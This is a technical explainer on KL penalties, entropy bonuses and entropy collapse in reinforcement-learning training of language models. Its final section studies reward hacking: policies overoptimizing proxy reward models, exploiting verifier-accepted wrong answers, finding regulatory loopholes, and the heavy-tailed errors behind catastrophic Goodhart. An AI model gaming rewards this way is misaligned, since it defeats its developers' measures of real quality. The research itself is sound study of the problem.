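Here $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the estimate for one token and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average. If $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the log-ratio and β = 0.05, then in the three-token example, token A, which the policy overuses, gets an adjustment of −0.013, and token C, which it underuses, gets +0.079. Tinker subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so when half the responses in a group are correct, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, rather than +1 and −1 as in the original GRPO.

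The reference model can differ too. Before training, Ziegler and colleagues lowered GPT-2's temperature, which concentrated probability on the more likely tokens. They used this modified model as both the starting policy and the reference, so their KL values measure distance from a narrower distribution than GPT-2's own.

### Adjusting β to reach a target KL

Even within one recipe, β doesn't determine how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore set a target KL and let β vary.

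The idea of adjusting the KL coefficient β during training came from a 2017 variant of PPO that penalized KL divergence from the sampling policy. After each round of updates, Schulman and colleagues compared the measured KL with a target. They doubled β if the KL was more than 1.5 times the target and halved it if the KL was less than the target divided by 1.5. With a target of 0.01, for example, β would double at a KL of 0.02 but stay the same at 0.012. The starting value of β hardly mattered, because the rule corrected it within a few rounds.

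Adapting β gained little over a well-chosen constant on their robotics tasks. The best adaptive setting scored 0.74 and the best fixed one, β = 3, scored 0.72. Fixed values of 0.3, 1 and 10 scored 0.62, 0.71 and 0.69. A stronger reason for adapting β was that it is hard to find one value that works across different problems, or throughout a single run.

Ziegler and colleagues applied a gentler rule to the divergence from the reference:

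$$e_t=\text{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9. The relative error is 3/6, or 0.5, which the rule clips to 0.2. The rule therefore multiplies β by 1.02, so a β of 0.1 becomes 0.102. A reading of 6.6 nats would raise β by 1%, and a reading of 3 would lower it by 2%.

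Clipping limits each change in β to at most 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 adjustments. β can still move far from its starting value over a full run. The runs on style tasks used 2 million samples in batches of 1,024, which allows nearly 2,000 adjustments at one per batch. Ziegler and colleagues set the target at 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations and 10 for cheerful ones, which is 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token over 24 tokens.

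A developer can either fix β and let training determine how far the policy diverges, or set a target divergence and have a controller adjust β during training to keep the policy near it. Using a controller makes runs easier to compare, but it requires a sensible target, and it is easy to choose a bad one when the reward is pass/fail.

In the earlier pass/fail example, the optimal policy is never more than 1.61 nats from the reference. A controller with a target of 6 nats would keep measuring a divergence below its target and cutting the coefficient by 2%. After 500 cuts, a β of 0.1 would have fallen to about 0.000004. The developer would have effectively removed the penalty without meaning to, and the policy could reach 6 nats only through changes that the reward doesn't require.

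Adaptive KL controllers have fallen out of use, according to Lambert. TRL still included one in version 0.11.4, but a later rewrite of the library removed it.

### Stopping at a target KL

A developer can also limit divergence by stopping early. In PPO, the developer can do this within a batch by measuring the KL between the sampling policy and the updated policy after each pass over the data, and skipping the remaining passes once the KL exceeds a limit. This is a trust region, and it matters only if the recipe makes several updates per batch. For scale, in one of Schulman and colleagues' runs on a simulated hopping robot, the first update moved the policy by about 0.02 nats.

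The developer can instead end the whole run, or keep an earlier checkpoint, when the KL from the reference reaches a limit. This needs no coefficient and adds little computation, because the reference model only has to score occasional samples. But a stopping rule doesn't influence how the policy reaches the limit. KL from a verbal habit counts toward the limit just as much as KL from better answers. A penalty pushes the policy to undo drift that doesn't increase reward.

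A run that stops as soon as it reaches its KL limit will probably score lower than one that keeps training under a penalty at the same KL, as an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues suggests. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on a known reward for positive sentiment, which let them estimate the best possible score at each KL by drawing many continuations from the reference and weighting each one by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training samples, PPO's policies scored well below the best possible for their KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. The experiment used short continuations and a 2019 model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to reasoning models.

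### Lowering β during the run

A schedule changes β according to the training step rather than the measured KL. Kakkar and colleagues, at the bank JPMorganChase, describe one in a paper from August 2026. Their policy receives a question about a database and may run trial queries, inspect columns and search for stored values over as many as eight turns before it answers. They trained it with GRPO on groups of 16 attempts and used this schedule:

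| Training steps | β |
|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 0.005 |
| 40 to 80 | 0.001 |
| From 80 | 0 |

The schedule was meant to keep the policy exploring early in training and then release it from the penalty. Kakkar and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, both with the schedule and with β at zero throughout. Without the penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within the first 40 steps and stayed low, and accuracy stopped improving. With the schedule, entropy declined more slowly, to 0.20, and accuracy was still rising after step 100. At the end of training, the model trained with the schedule was 2.09 percentage points more accurate when giving its single most likely answer, and 1.96 points more accurate when taking a vote among 16 answers.

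A coefficient of 0.005 can have such an effect because the penalty adds up over long responses, which could run to 8,000 tokens. At 0.02 nats per token, a 2,000-token response drifts by 40 nats, which at β = 0.005 counts as much as 0.2 of advantage. The penalty also acted on relatively few prompts, because Kakkar and colleagues discarded every group whose 16 attempts all got the same result. In those groups, the KL term would have acted alone.

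The comparison supports using some penalty early in training over using none. It gives no evidence for the decay itself, because no run held β at 0.005 or 0.001. The accuracy difference of 2.09 points is also modest, at about 32 of the 1,534 test questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of questions, before counting variation between training runs. The entropy curves are more persuasive, since they differ by a factor of two.

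The benefit may also depend on the starting model. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 began with an entropy of only 0.17, which fell to between 0.02 and 0.08 during training. Kakkar and colleagues say the schedule gave the best trajectory at this size too, but suggest that the low starting entropy partly explains the model's smaller gains from reinforcement learning.

In Dymetman's small experiment, training first at a moderate β reduced the later collapse at a very small β. This gives some independent reason to expect a decaying schedule to help, since it also lowers β in stages, but within a single run.

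### Tuning β

Thinking Machines advises developers to start β at 0.05 and adjust it according to the reward curves. Reward curves alone are a poor guide, because weakening the penalty usually lets the measured reward climb faster, whether or not the responses improve. Developers also need the KL from the reference and a measure of quality not used in training, such as human ratings, a separate judge or held-out problems.

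InstructGPT's developers used human ratings to choose the KL coefficient, β. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* shows ratings for a range of values, which were poor at both 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. The choice of β mattered even though these runs included the pretraining term.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* scored policies with a "gold" reward model, a separate scorer that stands in for human judgment and that the policy never trains on. Tuning β instead of keeping the default 0.05 raised PPO's gold score. Tuned PPO still scored lower than the paper's own method, which corrects the reward model as the policy's outputs move away from the text the reward model was trained on. Fixing some failures that seem to come from a badly chosen β may therefore require a better reward model.

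A coefficient sweep is more informative if it compares whole curves of reward against KL. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new algorithm with PPO on summarisation and dialogue, training both at several coefficients. It plots reward against KL for each algorithm, then has a language model judge their responses at each coefficient. Plotting the curves avoids crediting an algorithm with an advantage that comes only from drifting further from the reference model at the same β.

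Reward, KL and held-out quality are most useful when read together. If all three rise, there is no obvious reason to change the penalty. If reward and KL rise while held-out quality falls, the developer should try a larger β or go back to an earlier checkpoint. If KL and reward both stay flat, β may be too high, but a low learning rate or prompts that the policy always fails would produce the same pattern. Lambert notes that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. Logging the KL is therefore worthwhile even when the penalty is off. Lambert also shows a healthy run with β = 0, in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model earned steadily higher reward over about a million samples while its KL rose and then fluctuated.

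The useful range of β spans at least two orders of magnitude, so it helps to change β by factors of three or ten at first and to repeat the promising settings with different seeds. Researchers should also record in the log whether the KL is per token or per response.

For pass/fail rewards, the reference model's success rate determines how many nats of KL perfect accuracy requires, which gives a rough check on the measured KL. If the measured KL is much higher, the developer can read samples from both models to see what else changed, such as wording or length, and then decide whether to try a larger β.

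## What does an entropy bonus do that a KL penalty does not?

Unlike a KL penalty, an entropy bonus can spread out a policy even when the reference model strongly favours one answer. Researchers are interested in the bonus mainly because of entropy collapse, a fall in the policy's entropy almost to zero that is common in training on verifiable rewards. They disagree about whether the collapse holds back learning or merely accompanies it.

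### A penalty on distance from uniform

With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, training maximises $\mathbb{E}[r]+\alpha H(\pi)$, where the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. The loss therefore contains the term $-\alpha H(\pi)$. Let $U$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each of $V$ tokens a probability of $1/V$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,U)=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{1/V}=\log V-H(\pi)$$

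so the bonus $\alpha H(\pi)$ equals $\alpha\log V-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,U)$. Since $\log V$ is constant, rewarding entropy gives the same gradient as penalising reverse KL from the uniform distribution. In the three-token example, the reference is 0.069 nats from uniform and the policy is 0.486 nats away.

The two terms differ most clearly at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). The KL penalty's gradient is zero there. The gradient of the entropy with respect to a token's logit is $-\pi(y)\,(\log\pi(y)+H)$, which gives (−0.168, +0.052, +0.116) for tokens A, B and C. The bonus therefore makes A less likely and C more likely before any reward has favoured C.

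### Using both terms at once

A developer who uses both terms is in effect applying one KL penalty towards a different reference. For whole responses, collect the terms that contain $\log\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\alpha H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r]-(\alpha+\beta)\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)+\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Now define a flattened reference by raising each probability to a power below 1 and rescaling:

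$$\tilde\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}}{C},\qquad C=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}=(\alpha+\beta)(\log\tilde\pi+\log C)$. Substituting this turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-(\alpha+\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi)+(\alpha+\beta)\log C$$

The last term is constant, so the optimal policy is proportional to $\tilde\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$. When $\alpha=\beta$, the exponent on the reference is one half, and the three-token reference flattens to (0.42, 0.32, 0.26). When $\beta=0$, $\tilde\pi$ is uniform over every possible response.

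An entropy bonus evens out the odds between equally rewarded answers, which a KL penalty alone leaves as they were under the reference. If one of two correct solutions is 99 times as likely as the other under the reference, weighting the bonus and the penalty equally ($\alpha=\beta$) reduces the odds to about 10 to 1. Two correct samples then differ 17% of the time, up from 2%.

The bonus also raises the probability of unlikely wrong answers. In the earlier pass/fail example, the reference had two correct answers with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05. Suppose the remaining 80% is split evenly among 1,000 wrong answers. With $\alpha=\beta$, the flattened reference succeeds 2.1% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy succeeds 99.98% of the time without the bonus and 76% of the time with it.

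### Why a uniform target can produce nonsense

At most positions, only a few tokens in a 100,000-token vocabulary make sense. Suppose the reference gives ten sensible tokens 99% of the probability and spreads the other 1% evenly over the rest. Flattening this next-token distribution with $\alpha=\beta$ raises the share of the other tokens from 1% to 91%. Even with $\alpha$ at a tenth of $\beta$, their share rises to 3.4%, and the chance of writing 100 tokens without any of them falls from 37% under the reference to 3%. The reward counteracts this only when these tokens lower the response's score.

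The bonus can also be very large. A uniform choice among 100,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.5 nats, or 11,500 nats over a 1,000-token response. If the developer adds the whole response's entropy to a reward of 1 for a correct answer, then at $\alpha=0.001$ random text earns a bonus of 11.5, which outweighs the reward for being correct. If the developer first averages the entropy over tokens, the bonus is at most 0.0115, too small to outweigh that reward. Training starts far from random text and may never get there, but GRPO offers little protection if it does. Once every response to a prompt fails, all the advantages are zero and the gradient comes only from the bonus. It pushes the policy further towards uniform, whereas a KL penalty would pull it back to the reference.

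### How entropy collapses

A small change in the logits, $\Delta z$, changes the entropy at one position by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y),\ \Delta z(y)\big)$$

*CE-GPPO* (2025) uses a first-order expansion to show when an update lowers entropy. If an update of size $\eta$ changes each logit by $\eta$ times the token's advantage, entropy falls whenever log-probability and advantage have a positive covariance, meaning that likelier tokens tend to have higher advantages. An ordinary policy-gradient step also multiplies each change by the token's probability, which moves the logits of likelier tokens further.

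Suppose the policy gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and only A earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the covariance between log-probability and advantage is +0.168. With a step size of $\eta=0.1$, entropy falls by about 0.017 nats. If only C earns the reward, the covariance is −0.116 and entropy rises by about 0.012 nats. The rise is temporary because C eventually becomes the likeliest token, and reinforcing it further then lowers entropy.

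Large updates lower entropy for a second reason. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives an exact formula for policies of the form $\pi_\eta\propto\pi_{\text{old}}\,e^{\eta A}$:

$$\frac{dH}{d\eta}=-\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\eta}(\log\pi_{\text{old}},A)-\eta\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\eta}(A)$$

The variance term is never positive, so entropy can fall even when the covariance is zero.

### Trading entropy for reward

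Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the collapse in eleven open models from four families. They used three training algorithms, including GRPO, and set the KL coefficient to zero. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the run, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in score. Entropy $H$ and validation score $R$ closely followed

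$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Values fitted to the first 36 updates predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%. At zero entropy the formula gives a maximum score of $b-a$. Cui and colleagues concluded that models trade entropy for performance and stop improving when they run out of it. They also measured the covariance directly and found that it stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains the steady decline.

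A good fit doesn't show that low entropy caused the scores to level off. At low entropy, $e^H$ is close to $1+H$, so the curve is nearly a straight line, and any two quantities that change together and then flatten out could fit it. The fitted runs also used no entropy control.

Cui and colleagues' remedies are a better test of cause and effect. Both give each sampled token a covariance, calculated by multiplying its log-probability's deviation from the average by its advantage's deviation from the average. A small fraction of tokens with high covariance accounts for a disproportionate share of the total. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from some of these tokens, while KL-Cov keeps their gradient and adds a KL penalty. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists settings for KL-Cov that apply the penalty to the top 0.02% of tokens, with a coefficient of 1. The penalty measures divergence from the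 sampling policy, so it works like a trust region on those tokens.

verl's *Recipe* (2025), the researchers' page in the documentation of the training library verl, gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a raised upper clipping bound | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

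When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher, and KL-Cov also reached a better score. The fitted curve therefore describes runs without entropy control, not a general trade-off between entropy and reward. According to the page, both methods improved every benchmark, but in its results Clip-Cov scored slightly below GRPO on AMC, a set of competition problems, at both model sizes. The largest gains were on AIME. On the 2024 questions, KL-Cov raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 21.8 to 36.8, though raising the clipping bound alone brought it to 35.6.

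### Fixed and adaptive bonuses

Cui and colleagues reported that neither an ordinary entropy bonus nor a KL penalty to the reference was effective. But Kakkar and colleagues used a decaying KL penalty that slowed the fall in entropy, so a penalty can help in some settings.

A fixed entropy bonus is hard to tune. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried several coefficients on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with no KL penalty and responses of up to 4,096 tokens. A coefficient of 0.001 reduced the collapse in entropy, but doubling it to 0.002 made entropy rise continuously late in training. A coefficient of −0.001, which penalises entropy, made the collapse worse.

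The entropy bonus also reduced overconfidence. GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. Positive entropy coefficients weakened this effect, and the negative one strengthened it.

The developers of Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model, proposed adjusting the coefficient during training. With $H_k$ for the entropy at step $k$, $\delta$ for a threshold and $\Delta$ for a fixed increment, their rule is

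$$\alpha_k=\begin{cases}c_k & H_k<\delta\\ 0 & H_k\ge\delta\end{cases}\qquad c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+\Delta & H_k<\delta\\ c_k-\Delta & H_k\ge\delta\end{cases}$$

The bonus grows while entropy stays below the threshold and switches off once entropy reaches it. If $c$ starts at zero and $\Delta$ is 0.0001, ten low readings in a row raise $c$ to 0.001. Jin and colleagues set the threshold to the model's entropy before training, 0.366 nats per token. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that value while accuracy kept rising, so the model could improve without a lasting loss of entropy. Its final accuracy on AIME 2024 was 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO.

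### Raising the upper clipping bound

DAPO, the GRPO variant that also drops the KL penalty, raises the upper clipping bound from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower bound at 0.8. With a bound of 1.2, PPO's objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 0.012 if it starts at 0.01. A token that starts at 0.9 can't reach the bound, which would be a probability of 1.08, so the bound restricts rare tokens but not very common ones. Raising it lets rare but successful tokens gain more probability from each batch.

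Jin and colleagues found that this change prevented collapse and raised entropy. Lowering the lower bound to 0.72 made the collapse worse, because rare tokens with negative advantages could then lose more probability. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports the same two effects. The title of *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is consistent with these findings because it refers to clipping itself. Clipping at the upper bound lowers entropy, so raising that bound increases entropy by making such clipping rarer.

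Raising the bound works only if importance ratios move away from 1, which normally requires several updates per batch. Jin and colleagues saw entropy rise faster under the raised bound when they made more updates. Kakkar and colleagues also used bounds of 0.8 and 1.28 but made only one optimiser pass over each batch, so the raised bound had no effect if that pass was a single update. The method also has no target for entropy, so entropy can drift upwards.

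### Selecting tokens by advantage or entropy

Jin and colleagues argue that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of collapse. The policy samples common tokens most often, and a positive advantage makes the sampled token more likely at the expense of all the others. A negative advantage does the reverse. They therefore lowered the weight of positive-advantage tokens by 0.05 whenever entropy fell below 0.2 and raised it by 0.05 otherwise.

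*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to the advantage at tokens where the policy is uncertain. Words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", tend to appear at these positions. The method treats the entropy term as a constant, so no gradient pushes entropy up directly. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* found that this approach can speed up entropy collapse, because high-entropy positions already change the most and a larger advantage amplifies the change even when entropy is falling. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), which attributes most of the benefit of reinforcement learning to a minority of high-entropy tokens, favours a raised clipping bound over an entropy bonus.

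Jin and colleagues compared these methods on five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts per question:

| Method | Final entropy (nats per token) | Average accuracy (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 |
| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Upper clipping bound of 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
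| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 |
| Reweighted positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |
| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |
| Only advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |

The last two rows support the explanation based on positive advantages. Training only on tokens with advantages of zero or less kept entropy high, while training only on tokens with advantages of zero or more gave the lowest entropy in the table. Targeting covariance may matter less than Cui and colleagues suggest. When Jin and colleagues removed the gradient from randomly selected positive-advantage tokens, average accuracy was 44.9%, almost the same as with Clip-Cov. Pass@64 was lower, at 73.1%.

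A developer can also make fewer updates per batch. With one update per batch and no method for controlling entropy, GRPO finished with an entropy of 0.118, an average accuracy of 44.1% and a pass@64 of 74.4%.

### Does high entropy help?

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, entropy is only weakly related to average accuracy. Entropy varies sixtyfold across the table, while accuracy varies by only 3.4 points. Adding an entropy term to the advantage produced nearly the best accuracy even though entropy collapsed almost completely. Entropy is more closely related to pass@64, where every method that finished with an entropy above 0.18 beat four-update GRPO. Retaining entropy therefore seems to help when a user can draw many answers and pick a correct one. The differences are fairly small, however, given that a single AIME question changes the five-benchmark average for pass@64 by 0.7 points.

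The relationship between entropy and accuracy also depends on the task. Over the course of training, entropy had a rank correlation of −0.89 with average accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and +0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to +0.42. Keeping entropy high to improve mathematics could have lowered accuracy in programming, where four-update GRPO scored 12.4% and the raised clipping bound scored 5.9%.

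KL-Cov beat GRPO by 2.0 points on Cui and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model but trailed it by 1.5 points in average accuracy on Jin and colleagues' model of the same size. The papers used different starting models and benchmarks, so neither result settles whether preventing entropy collapse improves performance. The strongest evidence that it does is Cui and colleagues' much larger gain at 32 billion parameters, a size Jin and colleagues didn't test.

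Papers from 2026 still disagree about how useful entropy bonuses are. *Rethinking Exploration in RLVR* (Gu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes them as sensitive to their coefficients and only marginally useful. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defends the bonus when its coefficient adapts during training, and *Entropy Scheduling in Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tissue and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent gains from scheduling entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts updates by how much each contributes to the change in entropy, and reports better stability and final scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

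*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of many training runs, recommends Clip-Cov but gives examples in which entropy was misleading. One run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy while accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend. In other runs, entropy was low because the policy was concentrating on better answers. Some fall in entropy is a normal part of learning, since a perfect policy has zero entropy when only one token is correct.

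Token entropy is also different from variety in solutions. A policy can word the same solution in many ways, which raises entropy without adding a new solution. A replay method proposed by d'Aliberti and colleagues beat eight alternatives on both correctness and diversity of solutions, averaged over five tasks. One of those alternatives maximises entropy over meanings rather than tokens.

An entropy bonus also treats a rare correct solution the same as a rare mistake. In *Tropical Reinforcement Learning*, Asadulaev, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a policy finds two correct solutions, each with probability 0.30. Training raises one to 0.90 and lets the other fall to 0.05. The success rate improves from 60% to 95%, but the chance of seeing the second solution at least once in 20 samples falls from 99.9% to 64%. They argue that an entropy bonus doesn't remove the risk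 of losing a solution, because the policy still has to sample it again before training can reinforce it.

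## Does the penalty prevent reward hacking?

A KL penalty can keep a policy from adopting a hack that the reference model almost never produces. It helps much less when the reference model already hacks sometimes, or when a small shift in probability is enough to raise the reward. How well the penalty has worked depends on the kind of error in the reward, and early experiments studied errors in learned reward models.

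### Proxy scores and gold scores

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its comparisons of pairs of responses. They then optimised policies against a proxy and used the gold model only to measure the result.

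The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, call this divergence the canonical signature of reward hacking. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score depended on the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$:

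$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a'-b'd)$$

The second formula describes best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both formulas, the first constant sets the early gain and the second sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The first formula peaks at $\log d=a/b-1$, where its derivative is zero. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.4, the gold score would peak at 20 nats with a gain of 1.8, and the gain would fall to zero by 148 nats.

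Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, policies reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but the gold score at that KL did not measurably improve. The penalty affected the gold score the way early stopping does. They cautioned that this result could depend on the training settings.

This finding qualifies the apparent advantage of a penalty over a stopping rule in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment. Longer training under a penalty produced more reward at the same KL, but the reward in that experiment was the true objective. When the reward is an imperfect proxy, the extra reward may not improve the true objective at all.

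The choice of β can still affect the gold score, as it did for PPO in the later *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A better coefficient can stop a run closer to the peak gold score without raising that peak.

### How often does the reference hack?

A limit on KL restricts how far a policy moves from the reference but not in which direction. If the reference gives one particular correct answer 1% of the time and one particular hack 1% of the time, a policy that always gives that answer and a policy that always uses that hack are both 4.6 nats from the reference.

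Rarity does matter, though. Take a prompt that the model can't solve, where a hack earns a reward of 1 and every other response earns 0. The formula for pass/fail rewards then gives the probability that the optimal policy hacks:

| Hacks under the reference | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 99.6% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 69% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.003% | 2% | 99.8% |

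The policy mostly produces the hack once β drops below about $1/\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the hack's probability under the reference. For a one-in-a-million hack, the threshold is 0.072. These values of β multiply the KL of the whole response. The table also applies to correct answers that the reference rarely produces, so a penalty strong enough to block a rare hack also blocks an equally rare solution.

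When a prompt has both correct answers and hacks, the optimal policy keeps the odds between them the same as in the reference model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied how far training departs from this rule. They taught a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits, a task small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. For each of 64 problems, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong answer. On average across problems, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong before reinforcement learning. The researchers then varied how many problems shared an accepted wrong answer.

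When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one of 64 problems, training without a penalty cut the share of hacked answers from about 13% to 2.5%. The network uses the same weights for every problem, so training on the 63 problems where the verifier rejected an answer also made that answer less likely on the one where the verifier accepted it. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed this effect.

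Raising β to 0.3 also removed the benefit. The hacked share stayed at its starting level, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821, averaged over ten random seeds. The hacked share was 0.104 higher than without the penalty, so hacking can explain at most 0.104 of the 0.157 drop in accuracy. The rest presumably comes from problems the starting model rarely solved, where a strong penalty also keeps the success rate low.

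The opposite happened when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, because no problem's reward discouraged it. Under GRPO the hacked share rose by 0.66, so a return to the starting level would have been a large improvement. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the starting model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach. Their network is tiny, and they planted the hacks in its training data, so the numbers may not apply to language models. But the experiment shows that a penalty can increase hacking relative to training without one.

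A reference model that already finds the hacks may also explain why the penalty had so little effect in a larger experiment. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of which reproduce real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and wrote a strategy for scoring well under them. A second language model simulated the consequences and computed a score. The researchers measured recall, the share of later fixes whose loopholes the policy had found.

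They tested KL penalties on three environments, covering securities trading, international tax and bankruptcy:

| β | Average recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 |

Recall in each environment moves in steps of 0.1, so a difference of 0.03 in the average amounts to one loophole. An entropy bonus made little difference either. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3 was the most effective change, reducing recall to 0.57 by making the policy's attempts less varied.

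These results are weaker evidence against the penalty than they appear. Recall measures whether the policy ever found a loophole, not how often it used one. Across all 32 historical environments, sampling from the untrained model with the same budget found 54% of the loopholes, and reinforcement learning found 61%. A policy held exactly at the reference would therefore have found almost as many loopholes as the trained policies. The runs also lasted only ten iterations, which may have left the policy too close to the reference for the penalty to have much effect.

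### Rare responses with enormous rewards

A learned reward model adds another danger, because its scores may have no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso analysed this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), treating the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if, among the reference's responses, the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. In that case, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL while being no more useful than the reference.

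Suppose, for example, that a fraction $1/t^3$ of the reference's responses have an error above $t$, for every $t \ge 1$. A policy moves a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability onto those responses and otherwise copies the reference. Its KL divergence from the reference is then approximately $\varepsilon\ln(\varepsilon t^3)-\varepsilon$, and its average proxy reward rises by about $1.5\,\varepsilon t$.

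| Share moved, $\varepsilon$ | Error threshold, $t$ | KL (nats) | Rise in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 0.03 | 1,500 |
| 0.0001 | 1 billion | 0.005 | 150,000 |

The policy in the last row behaves like the reference 9,999 times out of 10,000, yet its average proxy reward is very high. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the reward grows in proportion to $t$, while the KL grows only with the logarithm of $t$. So for any β, a large enough $t$ makes the gain in reward exceed the penalty. If instead a fraction $e^{-t}$ of responses had an error above $t$, the KL would grow about as fast as the reward, and any β above 1 would keep the possible gain finite.

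Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty can lead to arbitrarily high utility when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. The reward models they measured in 2024 were consistent with light tails, so they found no sign that those models are prone to catastrophic Goodhart, though other rewards that developers might use could be. Catastrophic Goodhart can't occur with a verifier that gives only 0 or 1.

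A different divergence would remove the problem in the example. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in probability:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\Big)^2$$

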